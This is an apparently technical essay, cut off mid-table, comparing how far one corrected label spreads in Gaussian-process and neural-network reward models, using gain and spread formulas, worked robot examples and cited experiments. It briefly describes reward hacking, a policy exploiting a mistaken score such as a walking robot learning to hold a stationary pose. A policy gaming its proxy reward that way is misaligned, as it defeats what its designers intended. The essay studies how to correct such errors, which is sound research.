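# How far one correction spreads in a learned reward model: Gaussian processes and neural networks compared

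## Reward models, corrections and the claim in dispute

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a state, an action or an answer. Developers build reward models for tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving helpful answers or walking with a natural gait. The score serves as the objective for a second system, the policy, which produces the behaviour. A reward model is a proxy reward because it only approximates what people want, and some of its scores are wrong. Someone who notices a wrong score can relabel that case and update the model. People who discuss AI alignment often argue that a Gaussian process carries the new label over to similar cases while a neural network hardly changes, so a mistaken objective inside a network is hard to fix.

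*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard description of the two-part arrangement of reward model and policy. The reward model learns what to achieve from a user's feedback, and the policy then learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. Formally, a policy maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. In a language model, the history is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the next action is the next fragment of text.

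### Training from ratings and from comparisons

The most direct way to train a reward model is to ask the user for numerical rewards. DeepMind (2019) described a procedure in which the user assigns a reward to each transition (a state, the action taken there and the state that follows). A neural network then learns to predict those rewards by supervised learning. If the noise in the labels is Gaussian, this means minimising the squared difference between the label and the predicted reward.

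Many people find it hard to put a number on a behaviour and much easier to say which of two they prefer. Reward models for language models therefore mostly learn from comparisons, through a model of choice named after Bradley and Terry. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from it. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is an unrestricted score, turns this into

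$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss on that comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model $r_\theta$ gives to the choice the person made:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

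If the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, it gives the person's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over the whole dataset. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, and a comparison does not determine the absolute score of either answer.

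A reward model is usually a language model with an added linear layer. The language model computes a vector, called the hidden representation, for the prompt and answer together, and the linear layer turns that vector into a single number.

Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains against it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) lists the common algorithms for this step, including the policy gradient methods PPO and GRPO. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Because this is a search for high scores, it also finds cases where the high score is a mistake. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot whose reward model learned from demonstrations of walking. The model might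 also reward some odd stationary pose, and the policy could then learn to hold that pose instead of walking.

### Corrections, and why they are few

A correction is one new comparison or labelled example that someone adds because the reward model scored a case wrongly. For the robot, a person might label the stationary pose as bad.

Nobody can correct every wrong score. Reinforcement learning takes so many interactions that feedback on each one is usually impractical (Leike and colleagues, 2018). At that time, learning a single Atari game took weeks of real-time play. Large sets of human preferences are also often prohibitively expensive, according to Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point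 out that a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, and they expect each question to provide less as the model improves.

*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a framework that treats the expert's attention as scarce and applies each judgment to more cases. When an expert flags a flaw, software copies the label to semantically similar items before the data reaches the model. A reward model that generalised well from one label would make some of this copying unnecessary.

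A few corrections may still be enough when a hand-written reward function gives the wrong reward on only a few transitions, which can be enough to cause very poor behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a learned correction term to such a function. On their benchmarks, this method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The correction term is itself a neural network, which is some evidence against the idea that small corrections cannot be made to neural networks.

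### Gaussian processes and neural networks

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It is like a large collection of candidate reward functions, each with a weight. A new label raises the weight of the candidates that pass close to it and lowers the weight of the others. The prediction at any input is the weighted average of the candidates' values there. The rules of probability give an exact formula for this update, at least when the labels are numbers with Gaussian noise.

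How far a label's influence spreads depends on the kernel, a function of two inputs that sets how strongly the model correlates their values. With the most common kernels, the correlation weakens as the inputs move apart, and a parameter called the length-scale sets the distance over which it fades. The designer chooses this behaviour in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) assumes that states with similar features should have similar rewards. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) makes the same kind of assumption about a trainer's advice to raise or lower an action, and uses a kernel that spreads the advice smoothly.

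Bıyık and colleagues used a Gaussian process to learn what people wanted from a robot arm playing a version of mini-golf. They wanted to use active learning, in which the algorithm picks the most informative question to ask next, and they preferred a Gaussian process because a neural network's many extra parameters rule out active learning or cancel its advantage. Their reward function used a few well-chosen inputs. The golf task needed only two, the speed and angle of the shot, and similarity in these is a sensible guide to similarity in outcome. It is much less clear how to measure similarity between two paragraphs of text in an equivalent way.

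A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent trains it by working out which direction to move each weight to lower the average loss over the data, moving all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeating. *Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) explains that most of a network's computation happens during training and its outputs stay fixed afterwards, while a Gaussian process can take in new observations at the moment of use. The paper also lists two drawbacks of Gaussian processes: computation grows with the cube of the number of data points in the original method, and the choice of kernels is restricted.

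Correcting a network therefore requires further training, and two features of ordinary training limit what one example can do. The loss is an average, so a single new comparison among 100,000 counts for only a hundred-thousandth of it. The training steps are also small. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) explains why in its account of slow learning in game-playing networks. Every weight takes part in many predictions, so a large step to fit one new experience can destroy what the network has learned about others, an effect known as catastrophic interference. Small steps avoid this damage but make learning slow. The paper deals with estimates of future reward in Atari games, where the network learns from a long stream of play, but the constraint on step size applies to reward models as well.

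### The argument

Put together, these observations yield an argument in five steps:

1. People can supply only a few corrections to a reward model, so each correction has to repair many wrong scores.
2. A Gaussian process generalises a correction: one new label also changes the scores of similar cases.
3. A neural network barely changes in response to one correction.
4. The most capable AI systems learn their objectives with neural networks.
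5. Therefore the objectives of those systems resist repair.

The argument combines ideas from separate literatures. For reward models, the closest published discussion is a passage by Malomgré and Simoens on the trade-off between editing and generalising. Methods that keep their training examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, are easy to edit but struggle with high-dimensional inputs. Deep networks generalise far better, but their parameters are hard to edit. This trade-off only partly matches the argument. Malomgré and Simoens attribute the ease of editing to each data point having a *local* influence and causing no trouble elsewhere, whereas in step 2 the Gaussian process's advantage is the reach of its corrections. They also worry that an update may make a deep network forget other things, which is nearly the opposite of the argument's concern that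 the network will barely change.

### Gain and spread

The words "barely changes" in step 3 cover two different failures, and a little arithmetic separates them. Call the corrected case $x_0$, its new label $y$, the score before the correction $r(x_0)$ and the score afterwards $r'(x_0)$. The residual is $y - r(x_0)$, the size of the error that the person pointed out. The gain is the fraction of the residual that the model closes at the corrected case itself:

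$$\text{gain} = \frac{r'(x_0) - r(x_0)}{y - r(x_0)}.$$

The spread at some other case $x$ is the change there divided by the change at the corrected case:

$$\text{spread}(x) = \frac{r'(x) - r(x)}{r'(x_0) - r(x_0)}.$$

The change at any other case therefore equals the residual times the gain times the spread. A gain of 1 means that the model's score now matches the label. If the gain is 0, the score at the corrected case did not change and the spread is undefined. The spread is negative when the other score moves in the opposite direction.

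Suppose a reward model scores a state +1, but a person says the score should be −1. The residual is −2. Nearby states have the same error. In the robot's case, they would be the same stationary pose with the joints bent slightly differently, all scored +1 when they should be scored −1. The table gives invented values of gain and spread for three models, and the resulting scores.

| Model's response | Gain | Spread at a nearby state | New score, corrected state | New score, nearby state |
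|---|---|---|---|---|
| High gain, high spread | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.44 |
| Low gain, high spread | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| High gain, low spread | 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.80 | 0.98 |

Someone who looked only at the nearby state could not tell the last two models apart, but they need quite different treatment. If the gain is low, training longer on the same label or weighting it more heavily may be enough, and the neighbours will change too if the spread holds up during that training. If the spread is low, further training on that label is nearly useless because the model's prediction already almost matches it. The person would have to label the neighbours one at a time, or someone would have to change how the model represents them. Only low spread gives much support to the conclusion in step 5.

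The usual evidence for step 3 is mainly about the gain, since averaging and small steps both reduce how far the model moves at the corrected case. Small steps are used because of catastrophic interference, in which a correction spreads too far and changes cases that nobody wanted to change. He and Su (2019) measured spread in networks directly in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*. They trained classifiers for one step on one example and measured the absolute value of the same ratio. In nonlinear networks, it shrank as the inputs grew less alike, which is roughly the behavior that, according to step 2, only the Gaussian process has.

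High spread is desirable only when the correction reaches the right cases. If a state near the stationary pose is the start of a proper stride and deserves its +1, the model in the first row of the table will wrongly change that reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guard against this by penalizing changes to the rewards of trajectories that the original reward ranked as people did.

### Positions and open questions

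There are four views of the argument to consider. The first favours the Gaussian process because a single label moves a whole neighbourhood by a rule that anyone can inspect. The second emphasises that one example has too little effect on a neural network to matter. The third, more sceptical view is that in both models the spread of a correction depends mainly on the training procedure and the measure of similarity, not on the class of model. The fourth is that large pretrained networks should spread corrections better than any simple distance could, because their hidden representations group cases by meaning. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support for this last view. It shows that reward models that put a linear layer on those representations generalise better than the reward model implicit in a language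 model's own output probabilities, but this finding concerns training on a full dataset, not a single correction.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a measure of similarity can match the scope a person intends for a correction. Malomgré and Simoens note that, for an engineer, a change limited to the observed state is too narrow, while a global change may disturb behaviour worth keeping. It is also uncertain whether a correction survives once the policy is again optimised for high scores.

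The remaining dispute is whether engineers can build large reward models that accept single corrections. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) reports a small success with a learned reward over a three-dimensional cube. The method left the learned model unchanged and subtracted a Gaussian-shaped patch of reward around each verified flaw. After 12 rounds, no detected flaws remained, and all 783 sampled cells in the region to be preserved were intact. A language model's hidden representation has thousands of dimensions, too many to check cell by cell.

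## The case for Gaussian processes: one label changes a whole neighbourhood

Supporters of Gaussian processes start with the update formula. It gives the new score for every other case when someone adds one label, with separate factors for the gain and the spread. Supporters can also point to robotics experiments since 2011 in which Gaussian processes learned usable rewards from small numbers of ratings, comparisons or demonstrations.

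### The update for one label

Before the correction, the model has a mean score $r(x)$ for each case $x$. It also has a covariance $k(x,x')$, which is the kernel adjusted for all the data so far. A person then gives case $x_0$ the label $y$. The model treats $y$ as the true reward at $x_0$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

The true reward at any case $x$ and the label $y$ are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is $k(x,x_0)$, since the noise is independent of the reward, and the variance of the label is $k(x_0,x_0)+\sigma^2$. Observing one of two jointly Gaussian quantities shifts the expected value of the other along a regression line, whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the observed quantity. Multiplying that slope by the residual gives the update:

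$$r'(x) - r(x) = \frac{k(x,x_0)}{k(x_0,x_0)+\sigma^2}\,\big(y - r(x_0)\big).$$

Setting $x = x_0$ and dividing by the residual gives the gain. Dividing the change at $x$ by the change at $x_0$ gives the spread, and the noise cancels:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{k(x_0,x_0)}{k(x_0,x_0)+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{spread}(x) = \frac{k(x,x_0)}{k(x_0,x_0)}.$$

The gain depends on how uncertain the model was about the corrected case, compared with the noise in the label. If the uncertainty was much larger than the noise, the model's score for that case moves nearly all the way to the label. The spread depends only on the kernel and the earlier data, so lowering $\sigma^2$ for a more trusted label raises the gain without changing the spread.

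The label also reduces the model's uncertainty. The posterior variance at $x$ is

$$k'(x,x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_0)^2}{k(x_0,x_0)+\sigma^2},$$

so it falls most at the corrected case and hardly at all at cases with little covariance to it. The value of $y$ does not appear in this formula. A developer can therefore calculate how much a question would reduce the uncertainty before anyone answers it.

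*Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* presents the matrix form of the update, which handles many labels at once. Adding the labels one at a time gives the same scores, as long as the kernel's parameters stay fixed.

### A worked example

A common choice of kernel is the squared exponential,

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the length-scale and $s^2$, the signal variance, sets how far scores typically lie from the prior mean. Take the walking robot whose reward model wrongly scores a stationary pose +1. Suppose the prior mean is +1 everywhere, the signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1 and there are no earlier data. A person labels the pose −1. The residual is −2 and the gain is 1/1.1, or 0.91.

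| Distance from the corrected pose | Spread | Change in score | New score | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.82 | −0.82 | 0.09 |
| 1 length-scale | 0.61 | −1.10 | −0.10 | 0.67 |
| 2 length-scales | 0.14 | −0.25 | +0.75 | 0.98 |
| 3 length-scales | 0.01 | −0.02 | +0.98 | 1.00 |

One label turns the score negative at every state within about 1.1 length-scales. Beyond two length-scales, the label has almost no effect, and the variance is still close to its original value of 1. This fits the rule of thumb in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* that predictions more than one length-scale from the data are unreliable.

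Repeating the same label has little further effect. A second −1 label lowers the value at the pose from −0.82 to −0.90 and, at the state one length-scale away, from −0.10 to −0.16. The spread between them is still 0.61.

The table shows how the length-scale affects the new scores in an example where states differ only in how far the robot's knee bends. The distances between states stay fixed as the length-scale changes.

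| Difference in knee angle | Length-scale 5° | Length-scale 10° | Length-scale 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.82 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| 10° | +0.75 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| 20° | +1.00 | +0.75 | −0.10 |
| 30° | +1.00 | +0.98 | +0.41 |

The gain is the same in all three columns, but the range of angles that end up with a negative score grows with the length-scale, from about 5° either side of the pose to about 22°. Choosing a good length-scale is a separate problem. With the shortest, the person would have to label the pose again at 10°, while with the longest, the correction takes more than half a point off a state 30° away, which might be part of a normal stride.

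Earlier labels also affect how far a correction spreads, because $k$ is the covariance given the data so far. Suppose the length-scale is again 10°, and someone had already confirmed that the state with the knee bent 10° further is the start of a proper stride and deserves its +1. The later correction then lowers the stationary pose to −0.74 but the start of the stride only to +0.86, instead of −0.10. With the knee 10° straighter than in the stationary pose, the score drops to −0.39, which is lower than it would have been without the earlier label. This is because the reward falls between the two labelled states as the knee straightens, and the model extends that slope. A supporter of Gaussian processes would count this as a strength, since a person can protect good behaviour by labelling it and can calculate the effect exactly.

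### When the correction is a comparison

The exact formula does not apply to comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues work out this case for trajectories, which are complete sequences of robot behaviour. They assume that a person prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R(A)-R(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the probit model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model, with $\Phi$ in place of the logistic function.

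As with Bradley–Terry, only the difference between the two rewards matters. Bıyık and colleagues set the overall level by fixing the reward of an arbitrary reference point at zero. They build this into the kernel by subtracting a term, which has the same effect as starting the model with one known data point. As a result, behaviours close to the reference point have very little prior variance, so comparisons can move their scores only slightly.

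The posterior is also no longer Gaussian, because multiplying a bell curve by an S-shaped probability gives a skewed distribution. With many comparisons, its mean has no simple formula. Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable set of scores and fits a Gaussian around that peak with the same curvature. If $K$ is the prior covariance matrix of the compared items and $W$ is the matrix of negative second derivatives of the log-likelihood, the approximate posterior covariance is $(K^{-1}+W)^{-1}$. Another method, expectation propagation, is more accurate but slower.

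The pattern of spread is still simple for a single comparison. Suppose a person prefers a stride $b$ to the stationary pose $a$, and let $D$ be the resulting change in the gap between their scores. The change at any other case is

$$r'(x)-r(x) = \frac{k(x,b)-k(x,a)}{k(a,a)+k(b,b)-2k(a,b)}\,D.$$

The predicted reward rises for states that resemble the stride, falls for states that resemble the pose, and doesn't change for states equally similar to both. If the stride and the pose are far apart, the predicted reward for a state one length-scale from the pose falls 61% as much as it does for the pose itself, the same fraction as with a label.

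The pose moves much less here than it did when the person labelled it −1. With the same kernel and noise as before, both scores starting at +1, and the stride far from the pose, the Laplace approximation gives a gap of 0.66, with the stride at +1.33 and the pose at +0.67. The exact posterior mean gives a gap of 1.08, which puts the pose at +0.46. The approximation understates the movement in this case because the posterior is skewed, so its peak lies below its mean. There is also no target score to measure a residual against, so the gain has no direct equivalent.

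### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Some of the earliest evidence comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches an expert act and infers which reward function would explain the behaviour, without being given a score for any state. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun) models the reward as a Gaussian process over features of each state. The method searches for the rewards and kernel parameters that best explain the expert's choices, allowing for occasional mistakes.

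Their kernel gives each feature its own weight, which amounts to a separate length-scale, and the method learns these weights from the demonstrations. Features that do not affect the expert's behaviour get low weights, so two states on opposite sides of the map can have similar rewards if they agree on the features that matter.

One test used a grid of 32 by 32 cells containing coloured objects. The true reward was positive in cells both within three steps of one colour and within two steps of another, negative in cells near only the first colour, and zero elsewhere. The other colours had no effect on the reward. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the learned reward led to behaviour as good as the true reward. With 32 demonstrations, increasing the number of colours to as many as 12 did little harm.

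Levine and colleagues then applied the learned reward to four new random grids without further demonstrations, and it still worked well. They also tested the method on a simulated motorway where drivers should slow down near police vehicles. On the original road with discrete features, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than earlier methods, but on new roads it did much better. The earlier methods had learned a reward that explained the demonstrations without identifying the features it depended on.

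Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that would be hard for linear rewards. They expect a linear method to do about as well when features that add up to the right reward are already known. The smooth kernel also has trouble with rewards that are flat over wide areas and then jump, so for continuous features the researchers used a modified kernel that stretches the input space where the reward changes quickly. That kernel made it harder to find good parameters, so they had to restart the search from random points.

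Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, came closer to a direct test of spread. They simulated a car in a valley whose engine is so weak that the car has to reverse up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The learner saw the expert's action in half of the states, for example 60 out of 120, where each state was a combination of position and velocity. The Gaussian process predicted the reward in the rest. A policy trained on these predictions escaped the valley in about as many steps as one trained on the true reward.

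In a separate grid navigation test, Qiao and Beling measured how often the learner reached the expert's goal on 1,000 new problems. The Gaussian process did better than a linear method, especially with few demonstrations.

Both papers support the one-label formula's assumption that rewards at a few states can predict rewards at many others when the features are good. But both used demonstrations of whole behaviours as data, and neither measured the effect of adding one correction to a trained model.

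### Ratings and comparisons on real robots

The closest example of the one-label formula on real hardware is a grasping experiment in *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014). A robot arm with a five-fingered hand had to pick up a small cardboard box weighted with metal bars. A person occasionally rated a grasp on a scale from −1000 to 1000, and a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel predicted the ratings of the other grasps from the fingertip forces alone.

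The system asked for a rating only if its uncertainty about a promising grasp was well above the estimated noise in the person's ratings. The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials of 150 grasps each, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The trial with 6 ratings had, on average, one rating for every 25 grasps. The trial with 27 included a broken thumb joint, so the robot had to find a new way to hold the box. Because the new grasps produced forces far from anything the person had rated, the system was uncertain about them and asked for a burst of new ratings.

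Daniel and colleagues also wrote a simple reward by hand from the same force measurements. Using this reward, the robot learned to pick up the box but did not keep it in the right orientation. In a further trial, they reused the ratings from the first trial to train the robot to grasp a wooden pestle. The robot learned a reliable grasp with no new ratings. The pestle has a different shape and needs different joint angles, but a good grasp produces similar forces at the fingertips, so the old ratings still applied.

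This is good evidence that a rating can influence many unrated cases, though it rests on three main trials and one transfer trial. The system refitted the kernel's parameters as ratings came in, so a new rating could also change the length-scale, and the one-label formula describes only part of each update. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) expanded the work by adding a new rule for choosing questions and testing it on a real robot that had to swing a pendulum upright.

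Daniel and colleagues preferred ratings to comparisons partly because ratings carry more information. They cite a review that estimated people's capacity to distinguish stimuli along one dimension at 1.6 to 3.9 bits, which is more than a comparison can carry. Bıyık and colleagues used comparisons because people find them easier, and tried to make up for the lost information by choosing better questions.

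Two simulations compared a Gaussian process with a linear reward model. One was a driving task with four features, including speed and the distance to another car. The other was a task with two features, in which a robot knocks a falling capsule into a basket. When the simulated person's true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process learned it better than the linear model. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up.

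The mini-golf study tested the same methods with ten people. Each person privately assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets, then answered 15 questions for each of three methods. Five more random questions served as a test. At the end, the robot played the best shot according to each learned reward, and the person rated each shot out of 9.

| Method | Correct predictions on test questions | Rating of final shot |
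|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

A linear reward is always highest at the edge of the robot's range, so it could not favour a target in the middle, which explains its poor final shots. With random questions, the Gaussian process predicted people's choices no better than the linear model, so its advantage in accuracy came from combining it with well-chosen questions. Its posterior variance makes it possible to choose questions well, but that benefit is separate from spreading each label's effect to nearby inputs.

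### Exoskeletons

Recent work uses the same kind of model to fit exoskeletons, which are powered devices worn on the body, to individual people. The person must walk or lift with a new setting to give each piece of feedback, so a method that needs few corrections suits this task.

Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, studied how feedback spreads from one situation to another. Someone who likes a certain amount of ankle support at one walking speed may well like a similar amount at a slightly higher speed. Their Gaussian process takes both the device settings and the situation as inputs, with a separate length-scale for the situation. In their simulations, the situation ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, with a length-scale of 0.5. According to the kernel formula, a comparison made in one situation then changes scores in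 the next situation by 88% as much as in its own, and a comparison made at one end of the range changes scores at the other end by 14% as much.

They collected data from nine adults using ankle or elbow devices and tested the model on the recordings. With five trials per situation, they compared each model's map of a person's preferences with a reference map fitted to all of that person's data. Sharing feedback between situations raised the correlation with the reference map from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. A separate model for each situation would have needed about eight trials to match the ankle result and about six to match the elbow result.

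The benefit of sharing data depended on the assumption that preferences change gradually from one situation to the next. When Baek and colleagues simulated people whose preferences in different situations were unrelated, sharing gave worse results than keeping the situations separate. The advantage also shrank as feedback accumulated. With 20 trials per situation, the elbow map from shared data correlated slightly less well with the reference map than the map from separate data did. But the reference map came from separate models fitted to only 26 trials, which favours separate models at 20 trials. The shared model still better predicted answers that were not used to fit it.

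Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, used a Gaussian process to tune six settings of a hip exoskeleton from comparisons. In 20 rounds it found settings that users preferred, with a validation accuracy of 90.7%. Liu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system by Lee and colleagues that used a neural network called RankNet. That system first needed preference data from several people and then took 50 rounds to tune four settings. The two systems ran on different devices with different users, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is the closest these studies come to comparing a Gaussian process with a neural network. The other experiments mostly compared Gaussian processes with linear rewards, hand-written rewards or other Gaussian processes. They show that a flexible reward can be learned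 from little data, but not that a neural network would have failed at the same task.

A Gaussian process can still need many corrections. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated users whose rewards depended on eight outcomes, such as physical effort. Their Gaussian process needed 958 random comparisons before it predicted preferences with 10% error. Their best method of choosing questions cut this to 413, which at two minutes each would still take a real person almost 14 hours. Much of that effort went into telling apart options that were nearly equally good. On a test set without such pairs, about 50 comparisons were enough. A linear reward never reached 10% error.

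### The features behind the similarity

In all of these studies, people chose the inputs in advance, usually only a few. Fingertip forces worked for the pestle because someone had realised that good grasps of different objects produce similar forces. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* calls heavy reliance on hand-made features a bottleneck, and stacks several Gaussian processes so that the early ones can learn better features. Bıyık and colleagues say raw trajectories often have too many dimensions to be realistic inputs to their model.

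In simulations by Park and Collins, leaving out relevant features sharply increased the error, while adding unnecessary ones increased it only modestly. A missing feature can make different states indistinguishable. If the walking robot's reward model receives the joint angles but not the speeds, a frozen pose and a moment in mid-stride can have identical inputs. The spread between them is then exactly 1 for any kernel, so a label that penalises the pose penalises the stride by the same amount.

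## The case that neural networks barely change

A neural network also has an update formula, at least for one small training step. It resembles the Gaussian process formula, except that it divides the effect of each label by the number of training examples. This dilution is one reason to expect a network to barely change. Another is interference, where training on other examples pulls a corrected score back. Both reduce the gain. A flexible network might also fit a single odd label with a narrow spike, which would reduce the spread by leaving the surrounding scores unchanged.

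### One gradient step

Suppose a reward model $r_\theta$ trains on $N$ labelled examples with the squared loss

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - r_\theta(x_i)\big)^2.$$

One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i - r_\theta(x_i)\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x_i),$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x_i)$ lists how strongly the score at $x_i$ responds to each parameter. For a small step, the score at any case $x$ changes by roughly the inner product of $\Delta\theta$ with the gradient at $x$. If the model already fits every example except the newly corrected case $x_0$, only one term of the sum remains:

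$$r'(x) - r(x) \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\,\Theta(x,x_0)\,\big(y - r(x_0)\big), \qquad \Theta(x,x_0) = \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x_0).$$

The function $\Theta$ is the tangent kernel. It is large when the two scores depend on the same parameters in the same way. For this one step,

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\eta\,\Theta(x_0,x_0)}{N}, \qquad \text{spread}(x) = \frac{\Theta(x,x_0)}{\Theta(x_0,x_0)}.$$

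The learning rate and the size of the dataset don't affect how far a correction spreads. Averaging makes the whole correction smaller but not narrower.

He and Su derive the same expression for a step on a single example. They also calculate the spread for a two-layer network with random weights and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The spread is approximately $(x\cdot x_0+1)/(|x_0|^2+1)$ times the fraction of the units active at $x_0$ that are also active at $x$. In extremely wide networks, the tangent kernel stays almost constant during training, so these networks are equivalent to kernel methods. In ordinary networks, the kernel changes as the weights change, so the formula describes one step at a time.

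*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) divides the influence of one example on another into similarity, normalisation and the gap between prediction and label. With squared loss, the gap is the residual. With a Bradley–Terry comparison, it is the probability the model gave to the answer the person rejected. That probability is 0.88 if the model scores the rejected answer two points higher, and it never exceeds 1, however wrong the scores are.

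### Dilution by averaging

Suppose $\eta\,\Theta(x_0,x_0) = 0.5$ and the dataset has 10,000 examples. If the other examples neither speed up nor slow down the correction and the tangent kernel stays constant, each full-batch step removes 0.005% of the remaining residual. After $t$ steps the gain is $1-(1-0.00005)^t$.

| Training | Gain after 1 step | After 4 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
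| Average over 10,000 examples | 0.005% | 0.02% | 39% |
| The correction alone | 50% | 94% | 100% |

The walking robot's stationary pose was wrongly scored +1 and then relabelled −1. The first full-batch step lowers its score to 0.9999, while four steps on the correction alone lower it to −0.88. Smaller batches do not remove this difference. In batches of 100, the correction appears once every 100 steps and closes 0.5% of the residual each time, so 10,000 steps again close about 39% of it.

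A theorem also supports dilution. In *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025) study kernel methods that minimise an average loss by gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. They show that with a fixed kernel, the expected training time needed to fit a given fraction of the label noise grows at least in proportion to the number of examples.

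The best measurement in a realistic training run comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with some of the data replaced by new documents. The new documents came in matched pairs, and one from each pair was chosen at random for inclusion. The original run, whose data was otherwise the same, served as the control. Among 4,832 pairs, a single exposure raised the probability of a document's tokens by about 2% on average, relative to its partner. The effect on the log-probability grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures, and 32 exposures roughly doubled the probability per token. A low gain would produce this pattern, because each exposure would leave most of the error uncorrected.

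*TRAP* (2026) compares batch and single-example updates more directly. A batch step shared one update among sixteen medical cases, while a single-example step gave the whole update to one. The language model memorised more when each example received a larger update. With essays, where only a few tokens were sensitive, one step caused little memorisation, and several passes of batch training caused more.

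Two other results show that the simple formula misses part of how networks fit odd labels. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing all the labels with random ones. The number of times the network had to see each image fell as the dataset grew, whereas it would have stayed the same if each label were learned independently in batches of fixed size. Their fitted curve for reaching 95% accuracy gives about 59 presentations per image with a sixteenth of the dataset and about 36 with all of it. The limit for very large datasets was about 35 presentations for random labels and 10 for true ones, so an arbitrary label needs more repetition than one that fits a pattern.

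Liu and Lu (2026) found in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* that networks fitted wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones under full-batch training. They attribute this to a larger training signal from each wrong label. A label that disagrees with the others can therefore produce a stronger signal that partly offsets its dilution.

A developer can counter dilution by repeating the correction or giving it more weight. It is harder to say what happens to the corrected score once training on the other examples resumes.

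### Interference from other examples

The simplest form of interference is a direct conflict between labels. Suppose the training set contains nine states that the model cannot distinguish from the stationary pose, all labelled +1. After one label of −1 is added, the best score for all ten is their average, 0.8, and further training on the same ten labels will not lower it. A Gaussian process that cannot distinguish the states would give nearly the same score.

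When the model can tell the states apart, interference depends on the spread. Suppose a developer trains on the correction alone until the pose scores −1. This also lowers the score of a nearby state whose label in the training set is +1. The developer then trains on that neighbour until it scores +1 again. If the tangent kernel stays constant and is equally large at both cases, the results are:

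| Spread between the cases | Neighbour after the correction | Pose after the neighbour returns to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.80 | −0.98 |
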